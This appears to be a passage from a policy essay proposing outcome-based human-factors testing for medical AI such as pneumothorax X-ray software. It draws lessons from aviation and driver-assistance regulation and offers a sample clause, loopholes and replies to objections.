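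#### Flight decks

US and European rules require aircraft makers to show that a trained crew can use the flight deck safely and, as far as practicable, manage the errors it can be expected to make. Makers can show this through analysis, comparison with earlier aircraft, simulator sessions and flight tests.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer assumes how users will respond instead of testing it. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the movement without the other alerts that the sensor failure would also set off. According to a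 2020 congressional report, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic.

The assumption was made in another part of the certification, so the rule on flight deck design was not the main problem. The Safety Board recommended better methods for validating such assumptions. The case is a warning to anyone drafting a rule for AI, because a company can likewise test its interface thoroughly and still base its estimate of harm on an untested belief that physicians will catch the software's misses.

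Aviation, too, supplements certification with limits on use and with training. Ong and colleagues note that pilots may not use automatic landing outside its certified limits for wind and other conditions, and that EU rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

#### Driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, issue escalating warnings if not, and respond safely if the driver still does nothing. Authorities audit the maker's documents and test the car on a track and on public roads, and the maker must report safety problems after sale.

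This mandate only partly requires outcome tests, because most of its tests concern what the car does. A driver can keep their eyes on the road and still fail to notice that the car is drifting towards a barrier. The equivalent for the pneumothorax software would be to measure how long physicians look at each X-ray, which is useful but doesn't show whether they notice a collapsed lung.

The regulation is too new for anyone to judge its effect on crashes. American experience suggests that checking the mechanism isn't enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen how Autopilot kept drivers attentive. Four months later, the federal regulator began investigating whether the remedy worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

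### The drafter's choices

Rule writers first have to decide which AI systems to cover. A simple test would apply the rule when a wrong output could cause serious harm and the company relies on a person to catch it. FDA's discussion paper also uses the potential for harm as a criterion. A company that stopped relying on a person would have to show that its software is safe enough on its own.

The rule should require tests to measure the quality of people's decisions, with results reported separately for right and wrong AI outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the problem of proving awareness, which such a rule avoids because it applies whether physicians accept a wrong outline out of bias, tiredness or inexperience.

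An absolute threshold, such as "physicians must find 80 percent of the collapses that the software misses", is easy to understand but hard to set fairly. If the missed collapses are so faint that physicians alone find only 60 percent, no screen can pass, and if they are obvious, even a bad screen will pass. A comparison with unaided physicians reading the same X-rays corrects for difficulty. But poor readers would make the test too easy to pass, so the physicians must represent the real users, and the company must not weaken the comparison group by giving it a worse screen or less time.

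Most human factors evidence comes from the manufacturer. Willis would have independent experts do the testing at the company's expense, but an expert chosen by the company may want to be chosen again. It would be better for the regulator to assign the laboratory and the company to pay a fixed fee. Ho and colleagues regard independence and funding as the central institutional problems of AI evaluation. They also describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product before negotiators had the clause removed. A reliance rule should void such terms so that hospitals can run their own checks.

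A company must publicly register each test before it begins. Otherwise, the company could test in private and submit only the results it likes, and a product with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck would have a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵). The results should also be public, but the X-rays used in the test should stay secret if the laboratory wants to reuse them.

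Finally, the rule has to specify what happens when a product fails the test. A Jotwell review of Willis's work describes a range of consequences in consumer law, from helping regulators choose whom to investigate to treating a failed benchmark as unfair or deceptive in itself. In a later article, announced in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, Willis proposes ordering companies to reduce confusion to a set level by a deadline. A deadline suits a product already in use, because withdrawing software overnight could harm patients whose physicians depend on it. For a new product, the regulator can withhold approval until the company fixes the design.

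### A sample clause

A rule for the pneumothorax software might read:

1. Before selling the software, the provider shall pay for a test by a laboratory that the regulator assigns. At least 80 emergency physicians from at least eight hospitals shall take part, half of them trainees.
2. The laboratory shall assign half the physicians at random to use the software and half to work without it. Each shall read the same 100 X-rays. The software shall be wrong about ten: five missed collapses and five false outlines, drawn at random from its errors on X-rays that the provider did not use in development.
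3. The software passes if the laboratory shows, with 95 percent confidence in each case, that physicians using it (a) are right about more of the 100 X-rays than physicians without it, and (b) are right about the ten wrongly assessed X-rays no more than 10 percentage points less often than physicians without it.
4. The laboratory shall publish its plan before the test and the results within 30 days afterwards, whatever they are.
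5. If the software meets 3(a) but not 3(b), the regulator may approve it only if the provider has tested at least two other designs and neither prevented errors without causing more. In all other cases of failure, the provider shall change the design and repeat the test with new physicians.

Condition 3(b) is stricter than it looks, because the laboratory has to rule out a loss of more than 10 points. Suppose physicians without the software judge 80 percent of the ten X-rays correctly, and judgements by the same physician have the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier. With 40 physicians in each group, those using the software would have to judge about 77 percent correctly to pass. Software that caused no loss would still fail nearly one time in five by chance, so a careful company would recruit more than 80 physicians. The clause needs no statistical correction for having two conditions, since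 the software must meet both. Khosravi and Huo prove this for their own pair of comparisons.

Paragraph 5 exists because a strict rule could do harm. The software in the earlier example, which gained 15 correct readings for every 5 it lost, would easily meet 3(a) but miss 3(b) by a wide margin. Under paragraph 5, the company could still sell it after making a serious attempt to prevent the losses.

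#### Passing on paper

A company could comply with every word of this clause and sell a product that physicians trust too much.

The easiest way to get around such a rule is through the software's settings. For example, a company tests a version that withholds its output until the physician has recorded a reading, and it passes. The company then ships the same software with an option to show the output at once, and busy hospitals turn that option on within a month to save time. Physicians are now using the software without the feature that let it pass, because the test was of "the software" and not of a particular setting.

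The averages can also hide a problem with the least experienced physicians and the most dangerous error. Trainees' judgements on missed collapses make up a quarter of all the judgements on wrong outputs. If trainees' accuracy on those X-rays fell by 12 percentage points and accuracy elsewhere stayed the same, the average loss would be 3 points and the software would probably pass.

Five missed collapses in 100 X-rays are also far more than a hospital would see, and physicians who have caught two in one morning will look harder for a third.

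A drafter can fix some of these problems. The laboratory could test the least protective settings customers can choose, and the rule could apply 3(b) separately to trainees and missed collapses. But with 20 trainees in each group and five misses each, chance variation is so large that even a measured loss of zero couldn't rule out a true loss of 10 points. The company would need more trainees, or the regulator would have to accept a wider margin. Missed collapses will be more common in a test than in a hospital however the rule is worded, so it also has to require audits after sale.

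### Objections and replies

#### Cost and delay

If 80 physicians each read 100 X-rays at one minute per X-ray, they would spend a total of 133 hours. Their time would cost about $27,000 at $200 an hour, but recruiting them, confirming the diagnoses and paying the laboratory would probably cost much more. The maker of the pneumothorax software already has to run a reader study, and much of the work would overlap. The burden would be heavier for makers that don't have to run one, so the rule should apply only where a wrong output could do serious harm.

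Delay is the more serious worry, because patients lose the benefit of good software while they wait. Crowell & Moring report that FDA is considering a trade that would shorten the wait by relying more on monitoring after sale. But the monitoring has to work first, and STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 government audit in which FDA considered its own market surveillance "inadequate". A regulator could instead let a few hospitals use the software early, on condition that they audit a random sample of its outputs. Patients there would benefit sooner, and the audits would provide evidence that laboratory tests could not.

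#### Small firms

A fixed testing cost is a greater burden for a start-up than for a company with a hundred products, and ArentFox Schiff argues that regulating products throughout their life is already creating barriers to entry in healthcare AI. Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, because a missed collapse is just as dangerous whoever wrote the software.

The regulator can lower the cost for everyone by maintaining a shared collection of X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The laboratory would run each new product on the collection and use that product's own errors as the wrong outputs in the test. A clear test may even help small firms. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that vague standards are hardest on companies that can't afford a compliance department.

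#### Tests designed to be passed

Willis's comparison with emissions standards weakens her argument here. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A company could similarly design an interface to produce appropriate reliance only during testing, for example by tuning its warnings to the kinds of X-ray that laboratories favour.

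Researchers uncovered the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Regulators can similarly compare the test result with audits in hospitals, and reopen the approval if the two differ by more than a stated amount. Keeping the test X-rays secret and using a laboratory that the company didn't choose also make cheating harder. Companies will still find some ways to game the rule, but fewer than they would under an information mandate.

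#### Results that don't carry over

Wekenborg and colleagues warn that laboratory findings often fail to carry over to clinical work, where staff face time pressure, distractions and local routines. If an interface passes at eight hospitals, that is therefore weak evidence that it would pass at a ninth with older equipment and half the staff.

A regulator learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. Physicians who accept most of the wrong outputs even when they know they are taking part in a test are unlikely to do better on a night shift. The test works best as a minimum standard that keeps out the worst designs. A hospital can then check its own physicians with the random sampling that Khosravi and Huo propose, having some X-rays read without the software and comparing the results.

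#### No agreed right level of reliance

The sample clause needs only the correct diagnosis for each X-ray and a limit on how much worse the software may make physicians' performance when it is wrong. It doesn't specify how often physicians should follow the AI, because nobody can say that in general. The limit of 10 points is a value judgement, and a regulator should set it openly after hearing from patients and physicians, instead of letting the company set it in its risk file.

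The objection is much stronger in fields such as hiring, where people often disagree about the right answer. A mandate there could cover only clear errors, because a test with an invented answer key would only measure agreement with whoever wrote it. For the rest, lawmakers would have to rely on disclosure, appeals and limits on what the AI may decide.

#### General-purpose systems

A company can't test a general-purpose chatbot for every use, because people keep finding new ones. Regulators can't confine it to certified conditions as they do automatic landing. A rule can still be worthwhile without covering every use. It could apply when a company promotes its chatbot for a risky purpose, or when another business builds it into a product for that purpose. Bean and colleagues' recommendation to test with real users before deployment in healthcare fits this approach.

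A company could avoid testing by saying its chatbot isn't for medical advice, even while large numbers of people use it for that. Basing the requirement on actual use could close much of this gap. If the company's own records show that more than, say, 1 percent of conversations are about symptoms, it would have to test that use with members of the public, regardless of its terms of service. The company would object that popularity had created a duty it never accepted, but it knows better than anyone what people ask its product, and it can change the answers they get.
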